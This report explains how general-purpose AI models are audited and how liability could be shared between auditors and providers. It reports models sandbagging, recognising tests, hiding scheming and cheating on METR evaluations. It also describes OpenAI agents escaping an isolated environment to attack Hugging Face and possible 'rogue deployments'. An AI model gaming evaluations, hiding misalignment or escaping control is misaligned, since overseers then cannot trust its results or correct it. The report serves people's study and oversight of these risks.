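# Auditing general-purpose AI models, with liability shared between auditor and provider

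## What an AI audit is and what it means to share liability for it

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI model, or of the company that makes it, to determine whether a stated claim is true or whether the company meets a standard. Investors have long relied on outside auditors to check company accounts, and many researchers and policy groups want something similar for AI. A few would add a financial penalty for faulty audits. Under that proposal, the company audits itself, an outside auditor checks the company, and both can owe damages when a faulty audit contributes to harm.

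### Models, systems and providers

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known kind is the large language model, which reads and writes text. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model from the system around it. Its example is ChatGPT, which combines a model (at first GPT-3.5) with a filter that screens content. The distinction matters to an auditor because when ChatGPT refuses a request, the refusal may come from the filter. In that case, testing ChatGPT reveals little about the model itself, which another company might license and run without a filter.

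The provider is the company that develops the model and makes it available. American laws usually call it the developer. Gipiškis and colleagues use "provider" more broadly, to include "downstream" providers, meaning any firm that sells a product containing a general-purpose model. The audit proposal concerns the upstream company, which controls the model's training.

Much of the debate is about frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The EU's AI Act relies largely on computing power, and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) poses a risk to society at large. Because this threshold doesn't rise as the technology advances, a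 model can fall more than a year behind the state of the art and still exceed it.

### One claim, examined three ways

Suppose a provider announces: "this model refuses to help with biological weapons."

An evaluation is a test or measurement. For example, a tester might send a model several hundred requests for help with a pathogen, some blunt and some disguised as homework, and calculate how often it refuses. That refusal rate holds for those requests, that version of the model and that way of asking.

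To verify the provider's claim, an auditor checks what must be true for it to hold. The tested version must be the one customers use, and the provider must have reported all its test runs, including the unfavourable ones. The model must also keep refusing when someone tries to get round its refusals, and Gipiškis and colleagues list several methods that can do this. A user can make the request in a language that is rare in the training data. Someone with the right access can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), which may partly or completely override its safety training. If any of these methods succeeds, the claim is false as worded, whatever the refusal rate was.

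Besides evaluating and verifying, an auditor works to stated criteria, keeps a record of the evidence and signs a conclusion. An audit can also examine the company as well as the model. Good test results do little to protect the public if a thief can copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and strip out the refusals. Testing also offers little protection if the company's managers can release a model that has failed. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole risk from one isolated component. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit's assurance level, which is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, depends on that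 access and on the time and methods the auditor used.

Not everyone uses the word "audit" this way. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines an audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria. It allows that an audit may only check a company's claims. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes a third-party audit as an outside assessment of a model before release, which either judges the model's safety or only informs that judgement. This is much closer to testing the model than to inspecting the company. When someone reports that experts favour audits, it therefore helps to check which kind the experts meant.

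### Who does the examining

A model's developers can assess it themselves. They know it best and have access to all the material, and Goodman judges that such internal evaluations are currently more mature than independent ones. But she worries that people who grade their own work may be lenient.

In an internal audit, a team inside the provider, separate from the people who built the model, checks the company's controls and reports to the board. For the biological weapons claim, this team would ask whether the tests took place before release, who saw the results and what happened after a failure. Its members are still employees of the provider. Goodman observes that the effect of internal evaluation depends on how the findings are shared within the company and how much management cares. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) are harsher in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, arguing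 that internal auditing is insufficient and easily turns into "safety-washing", a show of diligence with little behind it. Compulsory publication of the findings is one possible remedy, but BSA, a software trade group, told NTIA that it would make companies look less hard for problems.

An external auditor comes from outside the provider, though the provider may well choose and pay it. Goodman calls an auditor hired this way a "second party" and lists third-party auditors separately. Most other writers call both third parties, which hides the important difference of whether the provider chooses and pays the auditor. Gipiškis and colleagues write that when the provider makes the selection, the candidates may come from a narrow circle or have a financial stake in whether they publicly report a model's shortcomings. An auditor may also be obliged to keep its findings confidential.

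A public body can appoint the auditor instead. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) proposed in 2026 that accredited private verifiers check developers under government supervision and carry out examinations that the government directs. The European model of product safety falls in between. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, asked EU legislators to require assessment of general-purpose AI by a "notified body" rather than rely on the provider's internal control. A member state approves each notified body for such work, but the manufacturer ordinarily picks one from the list and pays its fees. State approval keeps out incompetent auditors, but it does less about an auditor's wish to be hired again.

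These arrangements can coexist, and several authors want more than one. Consumer Reports (2023), the American consumer organisation, asked for both internal audits and external, adversarial ones. It also wanted public-interest researchers to have their own powers, because it thought third-party auditors might not always be disinterested.

### The legal terms

People harmed by someone else's carelessness ordinarily seek damages by suing for negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful person in that position, and caused their loss by doing so. An auditor who misses a flaw is therefore not negligent if a careful examination would also have missed it.

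Each element is hard to establish for an AI audit. The auditor's contract is with the provider, and the injured person may never have heard of either company. The standard of care is hard to define while the profession has few agreed methods. To prove that the bad audit led to the harm, the injured person must show that a careful auditor would have found the problem and that somebody would then have acted on it.

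If both the auditor and the provider are liable, another rule determines how much each pays. Under joint and several liability, the injured person may collect the whole loss from either one, so if one is bankrupt, the other pays for both. Under proportionate liability, each owes only its own share, and the injured person goes without whatever a bankrupt party cannot pay. The choice matters a great deal when a small audit firm shares liability with a very large AI company.

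Contribution and indemnity determine how the liable parties divide the loss between themselves. A party that has paid more than its share can use contribution to recover the excess from the other. An indemnity is a contract term in which one party agrees in advance to bear the other's liability. It doesn't affect the injured person's claim, only which party ultimately pays. An auditor with a full indemnity from a solvent provider would still be legally liable but would lose nothing apart from its reputation, so anyone who wants to use liability to discipline auditors has to decide whether to allow such terms.

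### The proposal and the reason for joining its parts

The proposal would require the provider to run an internal audit and submit to an external one, and would make both provider and auditor liable when a faulty audit contributes to harm.

The case for sharing liability starts with the auditor's dependence on the provider, which pays the fee and can hire another auditor next year. An auditor risks losing the contract by being strict, while any damage caused by its leniency may come years later and fall on strangers. Because of this dependence, Brundage and colleagues ask for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Liability addresses the same problem by giving the auditor something to lose if it passes a model that it should have failed.

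Goodman expects independent evaluators to usually start from the company's internal self-assessments, because they cannot recreate every test from scratch. An auditor who may have to pay for a wrong conclusion has a reason to probe those assessments before relying on them. The provider also has a reason to be honest in them, since it stays liable whatever the auditor concludes.

That last point explains why the proposal shares liability instead of simply moving it to the auditor. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, warned in a comment to NTIA of "liability-washing", in which a company buys an external audit to escape responsibility. If a clean report transferred the risk to the auditor, a company would have reason to buy one for that alone. The Future Society also objected to placing absolute liability on third-party auditors, because doing so would assume they can audit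 for novel risks, which they cannot.

There are also good objections to sharing liability. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, told NTIA that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit cutting-edge models. The threat of very large damages could drive some of them out of the business. Liability might also narrow the work of those who stay. ForHumanity, a non-profit that commented to NTIA, reasoned that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, AI audits should keep as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Such questions would work for checking whether a test took place, but much less well for judging whether a company's precautions are adequate, which is what the public most needs to know.

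Others want the law to reduce liability instead. A number of commenters told NTIA that researchers, and perhaps some auditors, should have a safe harbour, a rule that shields them from some liability if they meet stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues want such protection for good-faith auditing, provided that the auditor follows established best practice and that no "liability gap" results. Under that condition, a careful auditor would be safe under either approach, and the two sides disagree mostly about who decides what counts as careful.

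There is evidence that experts support the audits, but little about their views on the liability. Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 specialists in late 2024 on 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale risk. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. Between 59% and 79% said the same of governance structures that include internal audit teams, but that item also covered board risk committees, chief risk officers and ethics boards, so the result doesn't show what respondents thought of internal audit alone. Respondents were also asked to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, conditions under which the auditor's incentives are much less of a problem. None of the study's top eight measures concerns who pays when an audit is faulty.

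### Where the idea came from, and how far it is from law

NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published a report on AI accountability in March 2024 after receiving more than 1,400 public comments. The open questions in its chapter on liability, *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), include whether auditors should owe damages for faulty audits to the public, as its fiduciaries, as well as to the client. A fiduciary must by law act in someone else's interest. If auditors were fiduciaries of the public, they would owe duties to people other than the company that hired them, and a member of the public who was harmed would have a much stronger case against them.

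A footnote to that list quotes an early version of the shared-liability proposal, again from The Future Society's comment. It would divide liability between developers, deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) and auditors, so that all of them maintain high standards of diligence. In the quoted passage, The Future Society states only this principle. It does not choose between joint and several liability and proportionate liability, or give a formula for the shares.

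That September, The Future Society published a fuller plan for general-purpose AI, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). Its summary sets out three tiers of regulation, with the heaviest requirements for the roughly ten providers then at the cutting edge. The summary mentions neither audits nor shared liability, so the comment to NTIA is better evidence of where the idea began.

NTIA left its own question unanswered. It said that how AI liability operates was largely beyond the scope of the report, and it expected courts, agencies and legislatures to work that out over time. It recommended that federal agencies develop guidelines for audits, require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed, and work with others on how existing liability rules apply. In its discussion of who should be responsible for harm, NTIA cited no statute or bill that makes an AI auditor jointly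 liable with the company it audits.

Legislators have since taken up the audit half of the proposal. Two 2025 bills, Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Illinois's H.B. 3506, would require third-party audits or reviews. But requiring an audit does not determine who is liable for a bad audit. If the law does not assign that liability, an injured person would have to sue the auditor under ordinary negligence law, and would first have to persuade a court that the auditor owed a duty to someone it had no relationship with.

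## Deciding what an audit must establish, and what it cannot

Before anyone can owe damages for a faulty audit, it must be clear what the audit should have found. An auditor that spends a month testing a chatbot and reports that it behaves well has made no error about the security of the company's data centre, which it never examined, but readers may still assume that the report covers it. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap": the public believes that an audit guarantees things such as the absence of fraud, while the auditor accepted a much narrower task. To close the gap, the parties have to agree in advance on what the auditor will examine and how much access it will have, and be honest about what its tests can prove.

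### Choosing what to examine

An auditor can examine the model, the system that the provider builds around it, the security of the provider's files and computers, or the way the company makes decisions. A provider can pass any one of these audits and fail the other three. In the earlier example, the provider announces that its model refuses to help with biological weapons. Tests of the model show how often it refuses. Tests of the deployed system show whether filters and account checks stop a user whom the model would have helped. A security audit looks for ways to steal the weights, and a governance audit examines whether a bad test result would have delayed the release.

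Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, recommend three layers of audit: of the provider's organisation, of the model after its initial training and before release, and of the applications that other firms build on it. They think each layer is necessary because different companies control different risks. The provider is best placed to deal with problems in the training data, while only the firm that runs an application can address harms that depend on its setting. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide the work into governance, security and the model itself. They point out that governance and security audits are well established in other industries, so an auditor can borrow methods for those parts but has much less to borrow when testing a general-purpose model.

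Most of the effort nevertheless goes into the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite an earlier count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that treat how components fit together as central to the audit. Nearly two-thirds of these propose an approach instead of applying an existing one. They searched in November 2024, so their figures miss two busy years of work. But Brundage and colleagues describe much the same imbalance as of December 2025. They found that outside assessors concentrate on what models can do and pay comparatively little attention to risk governance or safety culture.

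The parties also have to choose which harms are in scope. Brundage and colleagues limit frontier audits to risks directly attributable to the company's action or inaction, which is sensible if liability is to follow. They list deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out diffuse effects like the gradual loss of human skills. They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and it covered all of them except those that involved no frontier AI or caused no very significant harm. This is some reassurance, though the database can't include kinds of harm that haven't happened yet.

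An auditor who has chosen what to audit still needs a criterion to judge it by. Mökander and colleagues note that statisticians have defined fairness in several ways that are often mutually exclusive. An auditor can report that a model meets a named definition, but can't settle which definition society ought to use. If a certificate contains only the word "fair" or "safe", readers can't tell which definition the auditor applied.

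### Accurate findings about the wrong thing

An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens.

An auditor may examine only the provider's best-behaved system, an error called portfolio blindness. A frontier developer keeps many models, including research versions, previews for partners, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an example. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, studied the speed of Anthropic's AI development between August and October 2026 and found that it had roughly doubled in a year. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the systems behind the acceleration were internal models that Anthropic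 had not released. Three of them finished training between July and October, and an auditor that examined only Anthropic's public products would have missed them.

Configuration drift is the second error. A provider can change how the product behaves without changing the model's weights, by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter, connecting it to a new tool or routing some customers to a different model. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in May without web access and the provider adds web access in June. The May report is still accurate about the version tested, but nobody uses that version any more. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each conclusion to state the conditions on which it rests and to lapse when those conditions change. They concede that there is no agreement yet on which changes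 are big enough to count, which this approach requires.

A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but help with it when a program splits the work into a long series of innocent-looking steps. Davis and colleagues compare this with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In their account, Boeing's control software went into service without adequate review of how it fitted into the aircraft, and the pilots lacked the training to handle the resulting errors. The aerospace industry therefore expects auditors to test the whole system for system-level faults. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes an AI example from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software) escaped an isolated environment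 and found an unauthorised way to communicate. Hundreds of them eventually joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Testing one agent alone would reveal little about what hundreds do once they can exchange messages.

An auditor that tests a model without its controls may also fail a company that deserves to pass, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk when the controls are strong.

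The last error is to confuse the security of the product with that of the model. A provider may protect its public service with log-ins, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, yet store the weights on poorly protected machines. Those measures do nothing once a thief has the weights. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have lost intellectual property related to AI research to theft. They don't say that the thieves took weights, but weights are among the most valuable files such a company has.

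Brundage and colleagues conclude from these errors that the auditor should examine the whole company, including its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. This is right if the audit is meant to establish whether the company is under control. But such an audit is expensive, and a narrow one is still worth having if the auditor signs an equally narrow conclusion. Problems arise when the provider advertises that conclusion as a broad one.

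### What each kind of access lets an auditor see

Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, which means they send requests to the model and read the replies, usually through an API (the interface that customers' software uses). They can count refusals and errors, but they can't see why the model answered as it did. Unless the provider lets them switch off the filters, they also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

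Grey-box access also gives the auditor a partial view inside the model, through its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) and its logits (the raw scores that determine how likely each possible next word is). Logits can reveal near misses. In a single test, a model that was 55% likely to begin a refusal may give the same reply as one that was 99% likely to, but it is much closer to failing. The chain of thought can reveal reasoning that the final answer leaves out, such as a suspicion that the request is a test.

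White-box access lets an auditor see a model's weights, architecture, training data and internal calculations. The auditor can check whether test questions leaked into the training data and study which internal patterns accompany a refusal. This is the most anyone can see of a model, but researchers still understand only part of what they see.

The labels "black-box" and "grey-box" can be inconsistent even within one paper. In their glossary, Brundage and colleagues count the chain of thought and the logits as grey-box access, but they include both in their lowest assurance level, which they describe as black-box. A contract should therefore list the specific items the auditor will receive, including a version of the model with its safeguards removed. An auditor that can test only the version with safeguards can't estimate how severe the harm would be if they failed.

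An auditor cannot tell from examining one model, however thoroughly, whether the company has another. Finding out requires access to the company's decision records, incident reports, staff for interviews and, above all, accounts of how it used its computing power. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, so if the declared training runs account for only part of what the company used, the auditor should ask about the rest. Brundage and colleagues caution that such accounting is technically hard and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take the company's word.

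Providers have a legitimate reason to hesitate, because anyone with deep access could leak the weights. Auditors can work on the provider's premises or in a secure computing environment that lets them run tests without copying anything. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though so far only on small systems that no customer uses. Stein and colleagues would give public bodies a direct role in grey-box and white-box testing, partly because the information is sensitive. If a provider refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, in line with financial auditing standards.

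### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine time, access and methods into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Their estimates of readiness date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; chain of thought and logits; written statements from the company | Private test suites; limited red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures); document review; a few interviews | Achievable now; early pilots done |
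| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; computing records; safety documents; staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for deliberate underperformance; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as managers make them | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
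| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; full access for several independent teams; short-notice visits | Verification of the hardware itself; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

The most important boundary lies between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Below AAL-3, an auditor can detect error but will probably miss deliberate deception. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. It finds glaring gaps between policy and paperwork, and dangerous abilities that surface under standard tests. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, so it can catch sloppy practice, rules that staff ignore and cherry-picked test results. But it still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively lying.

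An AAL-3 auditor should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, although a company that had corrupted the monitoring equipment could still fool the auditor. Only AAL-4 assumes a determined cheat with plenty of resources. Brundage and colleagues envision using it for something close to arms control, such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

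At the levels auditors can reach today, a provider that lies skilfully will probably get a clean report, even if the auditor does everything its level requires. A shared-liability rule that made the auditor pay whenever a clean report turned out to be wrong would therefore punish it for deception it could not have found.

The levels have rough counterparts in accounting, where a reviewer gives "limited" assurance and a full auditor gives "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues match reasonable assurance to AAL-2, but admit that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

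The scheme lacks evidence that the levels work as described. They specify what goes into an audit, and more time and deeper access plausibly catch more faults, but nobody has measured how many faults an AAL-2 audit finds that an AAL-1 audit misses. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access, which would at least show whether two competent teams reach the same conclusion.

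### Has anyone reached the second level?

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has since gained considerably more access, and its 2026 work is the best evidence of the progress outside auditors have made.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research. METR saw non-public evidence, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that the text did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, and METR considered the results weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to surveys of this kind. METR showed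 that the argument was inadequate, not that the risk was high. Fairly modest access was enough for this, because it's easier to show that an argument is flawed than to establish the truth.

The same month, METR published the results of a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* records that the companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. They could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. The main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), concerns "rogue deployments", in which AI agents keep working on their own and no person knows about it. METR considered it plausible that the agents these companies used internally could have launched a small one, and that they had a reason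 to. The pilot avoided portfolio blindness by including internal models, and the access was at least partly grey-box. But the assessment window for the four companies lasted only one month, and AAL-2 calls for months.

METR came closest in the autumn. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes about eleven weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with employees. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and its own estimates of their progress. He also wrote that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions.

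This study resembles AAL-2 in length and depth of access, but its subject was much narrower. METR aimed to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the acceleration came from AI. An AAL-2 auditor would also attack the safeguards, interview security and policy staff, and confirm that the models it tested were the ones in use. None of the published accounts mentions those steps or assigns the study an assurance level. METR seems to have had roughly AAL-2 access for one question, which falls short of an AAL-2 audit of the company. That access depended on Anthropic's invitation, though METR accepts no payment for such work.

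Outsiders also have difficulty checking the result. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a more worrying passage, in which METR states that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. For the spring pilot, METR had stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. Readers can therefore follow the reasoning much further in the pilot than in the later, deeper study. Giving an auditor more access doesn't automatically give more evidence to the public, or to a court that later has to decide whether the auditor was careful.

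### The arithmetic of a clean result

If an auditor sends a model 1,000 independent requests and sees no failures, the auditor can conclude that the model doesn't fail very often, but not that it never fails. A simple probability calculation shows how often it might still fail.

If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

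(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

When an audit finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound on the true failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that bound, the auditor would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At a million uses a day of the kind tested, that bound allows about 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far smaller or even zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the auditor would need about three million trials with no failures. If one of the original 1,000 trials had failed, the bound would have been about 0.47%, or 4,700 failures a day.

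These figures assume that users make ordinary requests, but an attacker can keep trying. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An auditor who runs 1,000 trials on the same model would see no failures 37% of the time.

The trials must also be independent, and often they aren't. An auditor may write 50 scenarios and reword each one 20 times to reach 1,000 trials. If the rewordings of a scenario always pass or fail together, the auditor has effectively run 50 trials, and the upper bound is about 5.8%, almost twenty times higher than for 1,000 independent trials.

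Selective reporting can also mislead an audit. A model that fails 0.3% of the time will get through a set of 1,000 trials without a failure about once in twenty. A provider that runs twenty such sets has a 64% chance of getting at least one with no failures, which it can then show to the auditor. The auditor therefore needs the record of every test run. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor fixes its questions, measurements and criteria for success before it sees any results.

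This arithmetic describes only the population of requests from which the auditor drew its tests. Suppose 1% of real uses involve long tasks in which the model operates other software, the model fails in a tenth of these, and the test set contains none of them. A million uses a day would then produce 1,000 such failures, and the auditor could run another million tests of the same kind as before without seeing one. The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is, because an auditor that picks difficult requests will usually find a higher failure rate than ordinary customers would. In either case, the auditor can't reliably apply a bound from the test set to daily use without first comparing the test requests with real ones.

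### When the tests themselves mislead

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and ecological validity if its conditions resemble those of actual use. METR's autumn study of Anthropic shows why a precise number may lack both. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and may not extend to messier work. The confidence interval accounts for statistical noise in the scores but not for the possibility that they measure the wrong thing.

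An auditor may also fail to bring out what the model can do, which is known as weak elicitation. It may write poor instructions, withhold useful tools or allow the model too little computing time, and so conclude that the model can't do something a more skilful user could get it to do. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-1 audit can't detect abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe, so a provider has little commercial reason to complain about it. An auditor can reduce the problem by reporting how many people tried to elicit the model's abilities, for how long, with which tools and on which version.

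Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for instance to stay below a threshold at which the company would have to add safeguards. An auditor that sees only the model's answers has little chance of distinguishing sandbagging from inability, which is why Brundage and colleagues want second-level auditors to investigate it using the model's internals.

A model may behave well because it recognises that someone is testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that the rate of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. An auditor therefore can't ignore this possibility or rely on a reassuring measurement from an earlier version of the same model, although the rise doesn't by itself prove that the model behaved better when it noticed a test. As a partial check, the auditor can compare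 the model's behaviour in trials where it mentions a test with its behaviour in the rest. But the model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and the auditor would then misclassify that trial.

Training can make misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended, harder to detect. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR wants developers to help answer several questions, including whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. A company that finds a model scheming in its written reasoning can train the model until the scheming no longer appears there. The auditor then has to determine whether the training removed the behaviour or only the signs of it, and clean transcripts alone cannot settle this.

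Models also cheat on evaluations, and the result can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores the cheating. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly gained access to hidden information that could help it complete METR's evaluations. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

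No scoring rule is right for every purpose. An audit of whether a model can complete a long task honestly shouldn't count a run in which it cheated as a success. But an audit of how much trouble a resourceful model could cause should take into account its ability to get around the rules. A provider could truthfully quote the lowest figure to appear cautious or the highest to impress customers, so an auditor should report the whole range and explain the scoring rule behind each figure.

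Finally, a test loses its value once a model has trained on the questions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without its consent. They also suggest planting distinctive "canary" text in the test set so that the auditor can check whether a model has learned it. These protections are modest and, like most of what auditors can do at present, are more likely to catch a careless company than a dishonest one.

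### What an auditor can sign

An auditor can defend a conclusion if it names the version tested, the settings, the dates, the access it had and the assumptions it made. With enough cooperation from the provider, it could sign any of these today:

- "In three weeks of testing this version through the API, we found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks."
- "We drew 1,000 independent requests from the population described here and saw no failures. At 95% confidence, the failure rate for that population is below about 0.3%."
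- "We repeated a sample of the company's own tests and obtained results consistent with those it reported."
- "In the records we examined, the company followed its written release procedure for this model."
- "The evidence that the company presents does not adequately support its conclusion."

It should refuse to sign the following, however much the provider would like to publish them:

- "This model cannot help anyone to build a biological weapon." Better elicitation, fine-tuning or a more persistent user might succeed where the auditor failed.
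- "The model will behave in use as it did in our tests." The tests may not resemble real use, and the model may have recognised them.
- "The company has no undisclosed models or major training runs." This takes the computing records and continuous monitoring of AAL-3.
- "Nobody at the company deceived us." Auditors at the first two levels largely assume honesty and have no reliable way of proving it.
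- "The weights are secure against theft." An auditor can list the weaknesses it looked for and didn't find, but a capable thief may use another.
- "The model is safe." The sentence names no criterion, no version and no date after which the reader should stop relying on it.

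## Setting up internal audit in a company that builds AI models

At the assurance levels possible today, an outside auditor depends heavily on the test results, safety documents and written statements that the company provides. That material is only as reliable as the company's own checks on it. In banks and most listed companies, internal audit is responsible for those checks.

Schuett (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "internal audit" in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In the loose sense, it is any audit that employees carry out. In corporate governance, it means only a permanent team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, and Schuett's argument is about this kind of team. Two engineers who review a colleague's model are doing an internal audit in the loose sense, but the board may never hear what they found.

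### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, publishes the three-lines model, which divides the work of managing risk. The first line is the teams that make and sell the product, who are responsible for the risks it creates. The second line is specialists who help those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee.

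The board needs internal audit, the third line, because most directors work part-time and know mainly what executives choose to tell them. As Schuett explains, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer's methods.

AI companies already have teams whose work looks like auditing. A safety team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests belongs to the first line, because it builds part of the product. The same team does second-line work if it writes the release rules and advises whether a model meets them. A red team is in the first line when developers use its attacks to improve a model, and in the second when it tests the model for a risk manager who can object to the launch. Security engineers who guard the weights are in the first line, while those who set security policy and check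 compliance are in the second. Anthropic's *Security Controls Assurance Lead* (2026), a job advertisement, describes a security governance team that "holds the company accountable", which is typical of the second line.

None of these teams is internal audit, however sceptical its members are. A red team can discover that a model gives out instructions for growing a pathogen, but it is badly placed to judge whether it had enough time or whether the executive it works for ignored its report. An internal auditor can judge both, provided they had no part in the testing or the launch. For the same reason, they shouldn't write the release rule or approve the release.

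### Schuett's case and its limits

When Schuett wrote, frontier developers seemed to have no team that checked whether their risk management worked, judging by public information. He thought this was a serious gap because methods for assessing AI risk are immature, so some are bound to be flawed.

He expects an internal audit team to find practices that don't work. A company may never test for a particular ability, or the people who want to release a model may be the ones interpreting its test results. An auditor could examine how the company chooses its tests and challenge overly favorable interpretations of the results. The auditor could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards prove inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

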